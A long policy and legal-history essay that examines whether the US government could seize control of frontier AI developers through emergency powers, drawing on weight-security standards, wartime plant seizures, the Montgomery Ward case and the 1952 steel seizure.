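# Whether governments would gain control of frontier AI anyway through emergency powers

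## The argument and the kinds of control it concerns

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to steal these models, and a company may be unable to keep out the most skilled services without help from its own government. Critics worry that a government that guards a developer's models and staff may end up controlling both. One reply is that accepting help would add little risk of government control, because governments can already compel, block or seize such companies and will do so if AI becomes important enough to national security. On this view, they would gain control anyway, whether or not they had a role in security. This "anyway" argument matters most in the United States, where most frontier developers have their headquarters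 and where Anthropic and the federal government clashed openly in 2026 over who decides how AI models are used.

### Weights, custody and security partnerships

A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that encode what the model can do. RAND, an American research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that someone who steals the finished weights avoids the expense of training, research and data collection. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million in computing alone. To run the stolen copy, the thief needs only enough computers and the model's architecture (the structure into which the numbers fit), which the weights may reveal. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The copy also runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

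Model weights are easier to guard than most of a developer's knowledge. They take up terabytes of storage, so a transfer is hard to hide, and most employees can work with a model through interfaces that prevent copying. A later RAND report contrasts weights with the techniques behind a model, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

Custody means physical possession of the weights, the keys that decrypt them and the machines that run them. It is separate from ownership, since a government could take custody of a model while the shareholders kept every share, or own a company whose weights sat on a server in another country.

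A security partnership is an arrangement in which a government helps guard a developer's models, staff or data centres against foreign states. The help can be as limited as advice, which a developer can follow without handing anything over to the government. In August 2026, for example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that writes technical standards, released draft security recommendations for AI data centres, which the law firm Wiley summarised in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described much more extensive help in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024): extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work inside rooms built for classified secrets, less freedom to leave, and eventually government protection of the data centres.

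### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Keeping a developer's weights safe from the most capable foreign states takes government help.
2. A government that gives this help gains some control over the developer.
3. The government could take that control regardless, through powers it already has or could quickly give itself.
4. Therefore the help costs little in added government control.

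The claim that AI developers need government help with security has credible support. RAND defines five levels of protection, and the highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. When Anthropic (2026) revised its voluntary safety policy in February, it cited RAND's judgement that this level is "currently not possible" and "will likely require assistance from the national security community." Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted a standard for reaching it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. Their design puts all development on a network with no outside connection. Inside it, the model weights sit in sealed "weight enclaves", each within a single building and with a physical limit on how fast data can leave.

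Much of this is construction and engineering that a company could commission itself. Thiergart and colleagues are less sure about vetting people, and leave open whether private background checks can catch a foreign state's agents or whether developers will need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new law. That makes a fairly strong case for some government help, but a weaker one for government guards.

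How much control the government gains by helping with security depends on who controls access. The draft standard borrows its building rules from those for American facilities that store classified intelligence, but it lets the company's own security officer accredit the site and replaces government clearances with the company's own, so a developer could meet it and keep full custody. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that the government could also leave custody with the companies but set very high security requirements and make them comply. The government would gain control more directly if intelligence agencies provided the security. Aschenbrenner thought they would have to, and in a June 2024 podcast interview, which *Control Plane* quotes, he added, "They're already controlling access to everything."

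The remaining claim is that the government could take control of frontier AI even without a security partnership. If this is false, such a partnership might be what gives the government control.

### Who believes it, and who doubts it

Aschenbrenner offered the best-known version of the argument in 2024, forecasting that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He did not think this required literal nationalisation. Developers might merge more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), or work for the US Department of Defense as Lockheed Martin does. He thought the need for security alone would be enough to bring the project about. His dates have not yet passed, but events had taken a less dramatic course by June 2026. That month, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize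 AI Labs?* judged that the United States was not close to formal nationalisation, and described privately owned developers that increasingly operate like regulated strategic infrastructure.

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, assumes that when the stakes are high enough, a determined state can rewrite the law, invoke emergency powers or take property, so the present wording of any one statute matters little. Most of the essay is about what a government would lose by using coercion. In its imagined scenario, the government ends up in charge of a company that has fallen behind its rivals, partly because researchers can quit.

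Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, came to a similar view. In *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'* (2024), he thought it implausible that the government would respond decisively at the right moment. In *Locked Down* (August 2026), he predicted that the state would tighten its control whatever anyone did, and asked how to limit the damage. He invites readers to use a language model, the export-control rules and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defence orders first, to work out how quickly a president could turn a developer into a "locked-down quasi-governmental body". He also describes developers holding back releases because officials asked them to, though no law required it. If he is right about this, a government can get some of what it wants without using formal powers.

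None of these writers works through the law. jhallard disclaims the expertise and sets the legal question aside, while Leicht leaves the analysis to the reader. A 2025 post, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, calls current laws adequate for taking control of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). But its author claims no expertise in law or government and relied on a quick chatbot summary for the list of statutes. The post's argument depends less on those statutes than on the belief that in a perceived crisis "government does what it wants". That claim is about how states behave, so past crises are a reasonable place to check it.

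Forethought, a research organisation, came closest to stating the argument in a 2024 note on whether Western countries should merge their AGI efforts into one project. It said that if power would concentrate heavily anyway, the extra concentration from a merger would matter less. But it disputed that premise, arguing that a government with security worries can use defence contracts and public-private partnerships instead of gathering everything into one project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives more weight to force, because a government has far more hard power than any company, can watch what the company does, and can take it over. It expects a private AGI project to become a government-led one anyway, "but one that was set up in haste", so on this view it still matters how the government takes control.

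The main doubters are researchers at Convergence Analysis who popularised the phrase "soft nationalization". In *Soft Nationalization* they use it for policy levers that let a government increase its control over an industry without taking full ownership. They think a full government consolidation of frontier AI is unlikely, for legal, political and practical reasons. The companies behind several frontier developers were each worth more than a trillion dollars at the time, and had built their long-term plans around the AI units that a government would have to separate from them. The researchers expect officials to use one lever after another as their worries grow, and to nationalise outright only as a last resort.

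The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because Convergence Analysis doubts that the government will take over in a single dramatic step but expects it to satisfy its security concerns in nearly every scenario. Whether that supports the "anyway" argument depends on how much control the government's levers can give it. A rule about whom a developer may sell to, for example, gives the government far less control than a copy of the developer's weights would.

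### Five kinds of control

The Cairo Review makes a similar point about the word "nationalization", which it divides into custody, authority over releases, control of access and the final say in decisions. Five kinds of control matter for the argument, and they need to be separated in the same way because a government can have a great deal of one and none of another.

*Stopping* a model means preventing its training, release or sale. To do this, the government needs only the developer's compliance, and sometimes it doesn't need that. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a government project that monopolised the necessary computing power would in effect ban large training runs everywhere else, without taking over any company.

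*Service* means getting the developer to run a model for the government, ahead of other customers if necessary. The United States has long experience of getting such service from defence contractors it does not own. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, lists the means: the government is the main buyer, issues security clearances, places its own employees in contractors' plants, and can require a company to put government orders first.

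*Terms* are the limits on what the government may do with the model it is using. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, when it and Anthropic came into conflict over terms in early 2026. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

*Direction* means deciding what the developer builds next. jhallard's essay illustrates how direction differs from terms with an invented sequel to the Anthropic dispute. The government wins the contract language it wants, then finds that the model refuses certain military and surveillance tasks because training has put those refusals into its weights. Officials must then demand a model that does not exist, and they cannot specify the result of a training run the way they might specify a ventilator or a mask.

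*Custody* means holding the model and running it without the company. A government with the weights, the keys and the machines can switch the model off, put it to work and ignore the developer's terms without the company's agreement. It can also try to retrain the model if it has people who know how. Custody depends heavily on physical possession, as some of Bostrom's ideas for protecting an AI company's investors show. The company could keep weights and data centres abroad. It could also fit its American data centres with remote kill-switches, so that they run only while a minimum number of foreign countries keep sending signed messages. A government that seized such a company might have no working model even if it won every legal battle.

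### Added control

The argument comes down to a subtraction, made separately for each kind of control:

added control = control with a security partnership − control the government could have got without one

For the conclusion to hold, the result must be close to zero for each of the five kinds of control, not just on average. If a government can already halt any release by order, guarding the developer's data centre adds almost nothing to its power to stop releases but may add a great deal to its custody. Averaging the two would hide the change that critics fear. The subtraction also covers only the drawback of a partnership and leaves out the benefit of keeping foreign spies out.

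People easily overstate what a government could get without a partnership because they tend to judge it by the powers written in statute. Those powers may be slow to use. jhallard estimates that a model handed over under pressure would fall behind its commercial rivals within about three months, so a power that takes a year of litigation would deliver an outdated model. If a determined government needed new laws, it would also have to wait for Congress to pass them. jhallard also expects one act of coercion to frighten investors across the whole industry, which might deter a president from using the power.

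A seizure normally begins with an order that judges, legislators and journalists can read, whereas officials who already control the AI might act before anyone outside knew. The target of a seizure may also resist, as the steel companies did in 1952 when they went to court and got their mills back from President Truman.

To see how these discounts work, suppose officials may lawfully demand a developer's weights, but the demand takes six months and has an even chance of failing in court. If a partnership gave them the decryption keys and control of the building, the same officials could get the weights in an afternoon. Someone who considered only legal powers would conclude that the partnership added no control, because those powers are the same in both cases.

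A partnership can also leave a government with less control than it would otherwise have, because the developer may be able to get promises in return for its cooperation. Under Bostrom's proposal, the US government would give up some of its current options, for instance by committing not to nationalise the company or force out its foreign shareholders. It is hard to know whether such promises would hold in an emergency. Forethought makes the related point that checks on a single national AGI project would be a matter of policy, and so easier to abandon than the pressure of real competitors. Officials also have one less reason to step in if a developer is already well guarded.

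The evidence comes from nine cases, from the plant seizures of the First World War to the actions against Anthropic in 2026. Each receives a score for stopping, service, terms, direction and custody. In the older cases, the mill, factory or warhead takes the place of the AI model. The scores reflect what the government obtained, how long it took, what it cost, who could see it happening and whether the owner managed to refuse.

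## Wartime seizures of American companies, 1917 to 1945

In December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson took control of almost every railroad in the country. Hanna, in *History of Nationalization in the US*, describes an industry in financial trouble, with workers who might strike and some companies that refused to cooperate with the board coordinating war traffic. The Army Appropriations Act of 1916 already gave Wilson the power to take the railroads, so he did not need a new law. His order left out only local city lines, and the government kept the railroads until 1920.

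The US government seized companies in labour disputes more than four dozen times during the Second World War, according to *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020). Blackman's book, which also covers other periods, lists 71 presidential seizures in labour disputes. President Harry Truman made 28 seizures between April 1945 and August 1946, according to the Independent Institute, some of which covered whole industries, such as meat packing.

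Seizure was rare compared with the number of disputes. The National War Labor Board, which settled wartime disputes between employers and unions, could not enforce its own orders. The federal appeals court ruling in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (Seventh Circuit, 1945) records that the Board and its branches handled about 362,000 cases between January 1942 and October 1944 and referred only 31 to the president. Most employers and unions accepted the Board's decisions, perhaps partly because they knew refusal could lead to seizure.

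### Seizure with the managers' help

A typical order left the managers in charge. In November 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt seized the plants of eight companies around Toledo, Ohio, including the vehicle maker Willys-Overland. *Executive Order 9496* (Roosevelt, 1944) allowed the Army to run the plants, hire workers and exercise the companies' contractual rights, but required it to let managers carry on "to the maximum degree possible" and to return each plant within 60 days of finding that production had recovered.

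In most seizures the company cooperated and ran the plant as the Army's agent, according to the Army's official history, *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959). Officers might insist on approving serious punishments of workers for the first few days, when managers were keen to retaliate against strikers, and then leave discipline to the company.

The Army took over leather tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, in this way in November 1943, after a breakaway union defied an order to end its strike. The plants reopened two days later with 82 per cent of their workers, and the Army left the following month. The tanneries made leather for pocketbooks and other civilian goods. In a memo that Fairchild and Grossman quote, a War Department labour official admitted that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such". The government wanted to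 show that nobody could ignore the Board. Roosevelt's officials were using a power over war production to enforce a labour policy.

### Montgomery Ward

Montgomery Ward was the country's second-largest mail-order company, with more than 600 shops, about 70,000 employees and 30 million customers. It sold goods ranging from groceries to farm machinery, and its own factories made less than 2 per cent of them. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions and Roosevelt's New Deal.

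In 1942 the Board ordered the company to accept its terms for a contract with the union at its Chicago warehouse. Avery said he would comply only if the president told him to. Roosevelt did, and the company signed a one-year contract. When it expired, Avery refused to renew it, arguing that the union no longer represented most of the workers. The Board told him to extend the contract while it checked, but he refused. The union went on strike on 12 April 1944. Roosevelt telegraphed both sides, and the strikers agreed to go back to work, but the company still refused to comply. On 25 April Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize the company's Chicago properties.

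Two days later Avery was still refusing to leave his office, so Attorney General Francis Biddle had soldiers carry him out. Newspapers across the country ran a front-page photograph of two soldiers carrying the chairman, who was nearly 70 and had his arms crossed. In a Gallup poll about 60 per cent of Americans called the seizure a mistake, and both houses of Congress investigated.

The seizure also achieved little. Waxman and Weitzman note that Avery could still manage most of the company's affairs by telephone, and the American Heritage Center (2018) writes that the Commerce Department "nominally ran" the business. On 9 May the union won a new election and the government returned the properties, before a judge had ruled on whether the seizure was lawful. Avery then refused again to extend the old contract.

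By December he was defying Board orders at shops in several cities, and workers in Detroit had gone on strike. In a statement published by the American Presidency Project, Roosevelt warned that workers in critical war plants might also strike. On 27 December he sent in the Army, over the objections of the War Department, which did not want to run a mail-order business.

This time the officer in charge, Major General Joseph Byron, left Avery at his desk and took the office next door. Time's *The Army's Here Again* reports that company officials would not hand over the books, so Byron's officers found the records themselves, and that by the end of the week Avery was "an executive with no work to do". According to Fairchild and Grossman, the Army also dismissed store managers and senior supervisors, and took over several more sites that the first ones needed in order to operate.

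Even so, the Army ran only a small part of the company. In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois counted 640 department stores, 190 catalogue offices and nine mail-order houses. Roosevelt's order covered properties in nine towns and cities, including the Chicago headquarters, from which Avery had managed everything else. Since May, the Army had separately been running one of the company's factories, which made aircraft parts.

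The government asked the district court to declare the seizure lawful, but the court refused. The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 let the president seize a strike-bound facility "equipped for the manufacture, production, or mining" of things useful to the war. Judge Sullivan held in January 1945 that the act did not cover a retailer, because a retailer distributes goods and does not produce them. He also held that the president could not seize a business far from any battlefield simply because he was commander in chief. But the judge let the Army stay while the government appealed.

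In June the Seventh Circuit reversed him by two votes to one. The majority borrowed a definition of "production" from an earlier labour law that included handling and transporting goods, and argued that courts should read wartime statutes broadly. They even wrote that children who collected waste paper were engaged in production. They did not decide whether the president could have acted without a statute, a question the Supreme Court faced when Truman seized the steel mills in 1952.

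The Army left on 18 October 1945, ending what Time called "a fumbling, inept experiment". The following month, in *Montgomery Ward & Co. v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court set aside the appeal ruling and ordered the case dismissed as moot, so the broad reading of "production" is not binding precedent.

On a scale of low, partial and high, the April seizure scores low for custody, because the chairman kept running the company by telephone, and low for terms, because he kept his conditions. It scores partial for service, because the strikers had gone back to work. The December seizure scores high for service and for custody of the sites it covered. It scores partial for terms, because the Army delayed imposing the union-membership rule for fear of damaging the government's court case and took until October to put most of the union's demands into effect. The railroads score high for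 both service and custody. These seizures largely did not test stopping or direction, because the government wanted the businesses to keep doing what they already did.

### When managers refused

In October 1941 the Army seized Air Associates, an aircraft-parts maker whose managers would not deal with the union. At the War Department's urging, the company's directors replaced them, and the new managers signed a union contract in December. The Army left three days later. Within three months production had fallen behind again, and Fairchild and Grossman report that it improved only when the old managers returned.

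That approach was no use at S. A. Woods, a Boston machinery company that made shells for the Army, because its president and vice-president held a controlling interest. The Army seized Woods in August 1942 after the company rejected a Board order. The managers would not help run it, so the Army had the Murray Company of Texas, which made cotton-processing machinery, operate the plants for the rest of the war. The Army never used this method again, but the case shows that a government could keep a factory running for three years without the owners' cooperation if it could find another company with the right skills.

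A government that seized a frontier AI developer would have fewer substitutes to run it, and most of them would be the developer's competitors. It might also lack the support of the staff. At Air Associates, Woods and Montgomery Ward, the union wanted the government to step in, and at the Salem tanneries, where the seizure targeted strikers, the managers helped. In each case the Army had the support of either the workers or the managers. If an AI developer's researchers sided with its executives, the government would have the support of neither group.

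### Paying for a seizure

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The leading case on wartime seizures is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951). In May 1943 the government took over most of the nation's coal mines to prevent a strike. Mine officials had to agree to act as the government's agents, fly the American flag and put up signs reading "United States Property!" Pewee, a mine operator, later sued for its entire operating loss of $36,128.96 during the five and a half months of government control.

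All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a taking, even though the company's own officials had kept running the mine, but they divided over what the government owed. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four justices, held that a government that takes over a business becomes its proprietor and must normally bear its losses. Justice Stanley Reed cast the fifth vote for compensation but thought the government should pay only for losses it had caused. The four dissenters would have awarded nothing. Pewee received $2,241.26, mainly the cost of a wage increase that followed a Board decision.

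If a developer was spending more than it earned, the difference between Black's rule and Reed's could be worth billions of dollars. But neither rule requires the government to buy the company. Compensation for a temporary seizure is usually the value of using the property, which is closer to rent than to a purchase price. Anthropic's closing share price on 19 November 2026, the day it went public, valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Buying it outright would cost at least roughly that much. If a court set the rent at 5 per cent of that value a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, six months' use would cost about $44 billion.

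That is still an enormous sum, but the government might not have to pay it for years. The government had returned Pewee's mine by October 1943, but the Supreme Court didn't settle the compensation until April 1951. A president who wanted a model urgently could seize it and leave the dispute over compensation to a successor.

### The powers still in force

Congress let the law behind the Montgomery Ward seizures expire after the war. Several other seizure powers are still in the U.S. Code, and the table lists the three that matter most for an AI developer. None mentions AI, and no court has decided whether they cover it, so the last two columns are judgements based on their wording.

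| Law | When it applies | What the president may do | Does a data centre fit? | Does a model fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. 3816 | A company fails to fill a mandatory order for the armed forces, in war or peace | Take and operate its plants, mines or other facilities | Plausibly | Doubtful |
| 10 U.S.C. 4882 (formerly 2538) | War is under way or imminent, and a company refuses a mandatory order | Take plants that can make arms or necessary military supplies | Only on a broad reading | Doubtful |
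| 47 U.S.C. 606 | For wire communications, the president proclaims a state or threat of war | Close, use or control communications facilities | Its network links do; its computers might | No |

The broadest of these powers in peacetime is 50 U.S.C. 3816, *Utilization of industry*. The government first places an order that the company must put ahead of its other work, as it must with a priority order under the Defense Production Act. The order must be for "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces. If the company refuses the order or fails to deliver on time, the president may take immediate possession of its facilities and must pay a fair rent. Executives who wilfully refuse to carry out the order can go to prison for up to three years.

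A data centre easily counts as a "facility", but a model is harder to classify as an article or material. A copy of the weights on a set of drives might qualify, whereas answering questions over the internet looks more like a service. The law also covers only the facilities of the company that received the order. If a developer rents its computers from a cloud provider, the government might have to place an order with the provider as well.

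The process is also slow. For any order above $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees of both houses, then wait through 60 days of continuous congressional session, during which either house may vote to block the order. The Supreme Court ruled against such one-house vetoes in 1983, but the waiting period may still apply. jhallard estimates that a coerced model would be outdated in about three months, and the wait alone would take up two of them.

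Section 2538, which has been numbered 10 U.S.C. 4882 since 2021, imposes no such wait. It applies only when war is under way or imminent, but does not define "imminent". It covers plants equipped to manufacture arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", and plants that could readily be converted to do so. A chip factory would probably count. For a data centre, the government would have to argue that training or copying a model is manufacturing. The Montgomery Ward appeal ruling offers only limited support for that argument, because the judges reasoned that "production" must mean something more than "manufacture", and the seizure clause of section 4882 refers only to manufacturing. Another law, 50 U.S.C. 82, covers factories that refuse orders for ships or naval war material, and fits a data centre even less well.

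The president can use the communications power in 47 U.S.C. 606, *War Powers of President*, even if no company has refused an order. Once the president has proclaimed a state or threat of war, subsection (d) lets the government close any "facility or station for wire communication", remove its equipment, or use and control it, with compensation for the owner. The cables and switches that connect a data centre to its customers fit that description well. The computers running the model would fit only if a court accepted that they were part of the communications service. The section's separate power over radio covers radio stations and transmitting devices that could serve as navigational aids, so it has little bearing on a data centre. Section 606 might therefore let a president cut a model off from the public within hours, but it would not require the developer to hand over the weights or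 the keys that decrypt them.

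## Truman's seizure of the steel mills, 1952

The Montgomery Ward litigation ended without settling whether a president may seize a business when no statute allows it. The question arose again in 1952, when President Truman took over most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike.

American troops had been fighting in Korea since the summer of 1950. Congress had paid for the war but never declared it. Truman proclaimed a national emergency that December, after China joined the fighting, and the government limited wages and prices to hold down inflation. In late 1951 the steelworkers' union asked for a raise, but the companies refused unless the government let them charge more for steel. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which oversaw the wage limits, and the union put off its strike while the Board considered the case.

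In March 1952 the Wage Stabilization Board recommended raises averaging 13.25 cents an hour that year, plus 2.5 cents the following January. The steelworkers' union accepted, but the companies wanted to raise their prices by $12 a ton, which Truman thought outrageous. In a broadcast published by the Truman Library (1952), he said the Board's terms would cost the companies $4 or $5 a ton, and that they were already making a profit of about $19.50 a ton.

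The strike was due to begin at 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. At 9:50 the evening before, Truman signed an order directing Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to take possession of the mills. The Truman Library's text of *Executive Order 10340* lists more than 80 companies and subsidiaries. The order relies on "the Constitution and laws of the United States" and on the president's position as commander in chief, without naming a particular statute. Sawyer could set pay and working conditions, but the managers were otherwise to carry on as before, and the companies could keep paying dividends. Sawyer told the company presidents to run their mills as operating managers for the United States, and the union called off the strike.

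### Fifty-five days

Lawyers for two of the steel companies reached a judge's front door 27 minutes after Truman finished speaking. The next day another judge, Alexander Holtzoff, refused to order the mills' immediate return. The case then went to Judge David Pine. According to the ABA Journal article *April 8, 1952*, the companies argued that the government would do them irreparable economic harm by imposing a wage scale.

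Holmes Baldridge, the assistant attorney general, damaged the government's case by confirming to Judge Pine that the government believed the Constitution limited the powers of Congress and the courts but not those of the president. Truman had to issue a statement acknowledging that his powers had limits.

On 30 April Pine ordered Sawyer to give up the mills. Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* says the decision "shocked the nation". The steelworkers walked out within minutes of the news. The federal appeals court suspended Pine's order the same day, by five votes to four, so the government kept the mills while it appealed. The workers returned within days.

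The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May without waiting for the appeals court to decide it. The White House had brought the steel companies and the union together that day, and the talks were going well. Then they learned that, until the Court ruled, the government would keep the mills but could not raise wages, which left the companies with little reason to settle.

Roosevelt or Truman had appointed all nine justices, and many observers expected Truman to win. On 2 June the Court ruled against him six to three. Within minutes he told Sawyer to return the mills, which he had held for 55 days. The steelworkers went on strike again for 53 days, until they settled on 24 July on roughly the terms the union had proposed four months earlier.

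On the scale used for the wartime seizures, the steel seizure scores partial for service, because the government kept steel production going for most of eight weeks but lost it as soon as it lost the mills. It scores low for terms, because the owners never accepted the Board's settlement and the Court stopped Sawyer from imposing higher wages. It also scores low for custody, because the government had legal possession of the mills but the companies' own executives ran them throughout. Truman did not try to stop production or change what the mills made, so the case does not test stopping or direction.

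### Why Truman lost

Justice Hugo Black wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that the president's power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". The government did not claim that any statute authorised the seizure, so it had to rely on the Constitution. Black accepted that commanders have broad powers where armies are fighting, but he would not extend them to a labour dispute at home. "This is a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities," he wrote. He also held that Truman could not rely on his duty to carry out the laws, because the order set a new policy and rules for enforcing it, as a statute does.

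The government also argued that the companies did not need an injunction because they could sue for compensation later. Black doubted this, because earlier cases suggested that owners might have no claim when officials took their property without legal authority. He added that the damage from the government running a going business would be hard to measure. An AI developer could make the same argument for an early injunction, perhaps more easily than a steel company, because the loss of its commercial lead would be hard to price.

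In 1947, while Congress was writing the Taft-Hartley Act, a law on unions and strikes, the House of Representatives voted more than three to one against an amendment that would have let the president seize plants in an emergency. Congress instead let the president ask a court to delay a dangerous strike for up to 80 days, after which he was to report back to Congress.

Justice Felix Frankfurter gave this history great weight. He counted at least 16 laws since 1916 that allowed the government to seize businesses, all of which limited when or for how long it could do so. He considered Congress's 1947 decision as clear as a law forbidding the president to seize plants and telling him to ask Congress if a particular crisis called for it. Truman had reported to Congress the morning after the seizure and again on 21 April, inviting it to overrule him. Congress did nothing, but Frankfurter did not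 treat its inaction as permission because it had already decided the question in 1947.

### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson joined Black's opinion but wrote his own as well, and judges now use his more than any other in the case. He sorted presidential actions by how they stand in relation to Congress:

- *Maximum authority.* The president acts with the express or implied permission of Congress, and so has his own powers plus whatever Congress can give him. Anyone who challenges a seizure of this kind has a heavy burden.
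- *The zone of twilight.* Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president must rely on his own powers, and the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
- *The lowest ebb.* The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. He can win only if the Constitution gives him a power over the subject that Congress cannot touch.

Jackson judged that Truman's power to seize the steel mills was at its "lowest ebb". He reasoned that Congress had already covered the subject with laws on taking plants for defence needs and on handling national strikes, and that Truman had followed none of their procedures.

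In 1941, before the United States was at war, Jackson had publicly defended the seizure of a strike-bound aircraft plant in California as Roosevelt's attorney general. In the steel case he distinguished that seizure on several grounds, including that the company had defence contracts with the government and had all but consented. He also refused to let his "earlier partisan advocacy" bind him as a judge.

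Justice Jackson was especially worried by the claim that Truman could seize the steel mills because he had sent troops to Korea. If the Court accepted it, a president could increase his power at home by starting a military operation abroad. Jackson suspected that the framers of the Constitution left out a general emergency power because such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

Only Black and Justice William Douglas took the strict view that a president always needs a specific grant of power. Douglas added that because the government must pay for property it takes, and only Congress can raise the money, only Congress can authorise the taking or approve it afterwards. This argument is clearly strong for a company as expensive as a frontier developer.

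The other four justices in the majority were more cautious. Justice Tom Clark thought the president had extensive power in a grave emergency, provided that Congress had not laid down a procedure for it. Justice Harold Burton left open whether a president could act alone in the face of an imminent invasion or attack. Frankfurter left open the same question for a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. Jackson thought a president might be able to act in a "zone of twilight", where Congress had neither granted nor denied the power. Since the three dissenters would have upheld even the steel seizure, seven of the nine justices left at least some room for a president to act without a statute. A president would have a much stronger case than Truman had in a sudden crisis that Congress had never addressed.

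### The laws Truman did not use

Truman said in his broadcast that he would not use Taft-Hartley because a board of inquiry had to report before the government could ask for an injunction, and he expected the mills to be shut for a week or two while it worked. The union had also delayed its strike by 99 days already, longer than the 80 days a court could order. His other reasons were that he had vetoed the law in 1947 (Congress overrode him) and that he blamed the companies for the dispute, whereas an injunction would have restrained the workers.

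Two laws also allowed Truman to seize plants. One of them, the Defense Production Act, let the government take plants by condemnation, the legal process for compulsory purchase. Government lawyers told the Court that this was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Congress let that part of the act lapse in 1953.

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the law on unfilled military orders that survives as 50 U.S.C. 3816, suited the crisis better. One clause dealt with steel producers that did not set aside steel for defence as directed. But Justice Department lawyers were concerned that the act did not say whether it covered a company that failed to fill an order because of a strike. They also saw a problem in that the government did not usually buy steel from the mills itself, but left that to the companies that made its tanks and shells. Defence officials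 also thought the procedure was too slow.

Clark, who had been Truman's attorney general until 1949, disagreed. He wrote that the government could have ordered the steel itself and told the mills to ship it to the weapons makers. The procedure did not have to be slow, either. In September 1918, under an earlier law, officials served a compulsory order on an enamelling company in Pennsylvania and seized its plant the same day. They seized the gunmaker Smith & Wesson within about a week of issuing an order it failed to fill.

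After the ruling, Truman asked Congress for a law allowing him to seize the mills. Congress asked him to use Taft-Hartley instead. In July, with the strike in its eighth week, he threatened to use section 18 after all, and the two sides settled. The threat may have helped, though both sides had other reasons to make a deal after seven weeks without wages or sales.

This history gives the "anyway" argument some support. Truman lost because he chose to act without a statute, even though he had one that might well have worked. A president advised by more careful lawyers would probably start with the compulsory order. That could now take longer than the same-day seizures of 1918, because Congress has since added a 60-day wait for orders above $25 million. A president might try to avoid the wait by placing a smaller order. Clark pointed out that failure to fill an order could justify seizing a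 plant even if the order did not cover the plant's whole capacity. No court has ruled on whether that would work against an AI developer.

### The dissent

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, began with the facts of the emergency, which the companies had not disputed in court. American forces had suffered more than 108,000 casualties in Korea. The Secretary of Defense had sworn that a stoppage would soon cut weapons and ammunition production. For one type of steel, he said, 35 per cent went into ammunition, and 80 per cent of that ammunition was going to Korea.

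Vinson argued that Congress had ordered both a military build-up and price controls. A strike would wreck the build-up, and the companies could not be given higher prices to avert it without wrecking the controls. Truman's seizure of the mills kept both programmes going until Congress could decide what to do, and he had promised to accept its decision. Vinson complained that under the majority's "messenger-boy concept" of the presidency, Truman could only have sent Congress a recommendation.

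Vinson also cited precedents. Abraham Lincoln seized railways and telegraph lines in 1861 without a statute, and Congress confirmed the power months later. In 1909 President Taft withdrew public oil lands from sale although a statute had opened them to buyers, and the Supreme Court upheld him. Congress had rejected a proposal to grant the power Truman used, but, as Vinson pointed out, no law prohibited the seizure.

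Frankfurter's reply on the precedents was strong. The oil-lands ruling rested on 252 similar withdrawals over 80 years, all of public land. Among seizures of private industry, he excluded those authorized by statute or made during a declared war, which left only three, all between June and December 1941. Vinson's argument about the practical problem was stronger than his argument from precedent. Congress can be slow in an emergency, and in 1952 it neither approved nor ended the seizure.

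The severity of the emergency was debatable. Truman said there was no stockpile of the kinds of steel that defence needed, but many other industries had plenty of steel in store. Public opinion had turned against the seizure, and newspapers condemned it almost unanimously. William Rehnquist, who was then Justice Robert Jackson's law clerk and later became chief justice, wondered whether the Court would have ruled the same way if the public had not turned against the Korean War. A president who seized an AI developer after a frightening attack might have much more public support.

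### What the ruling forbids, and *Dames & Moore*

Under *Youngstown*, a president may not seize private industry on his own authority when Congress has dealt with the subject and withheld the power. The government can still take a company if Congress authorizes it by statute and the owners are compensated. Justice Black wrote that the power of Congress to adopt such a policy was "beyond question". The U.S. Supreme Court has not contradicted jhallard's assumption that a determined state can rewrite the law, but getting Congress to act is difficult, as Truman found in June 1952.

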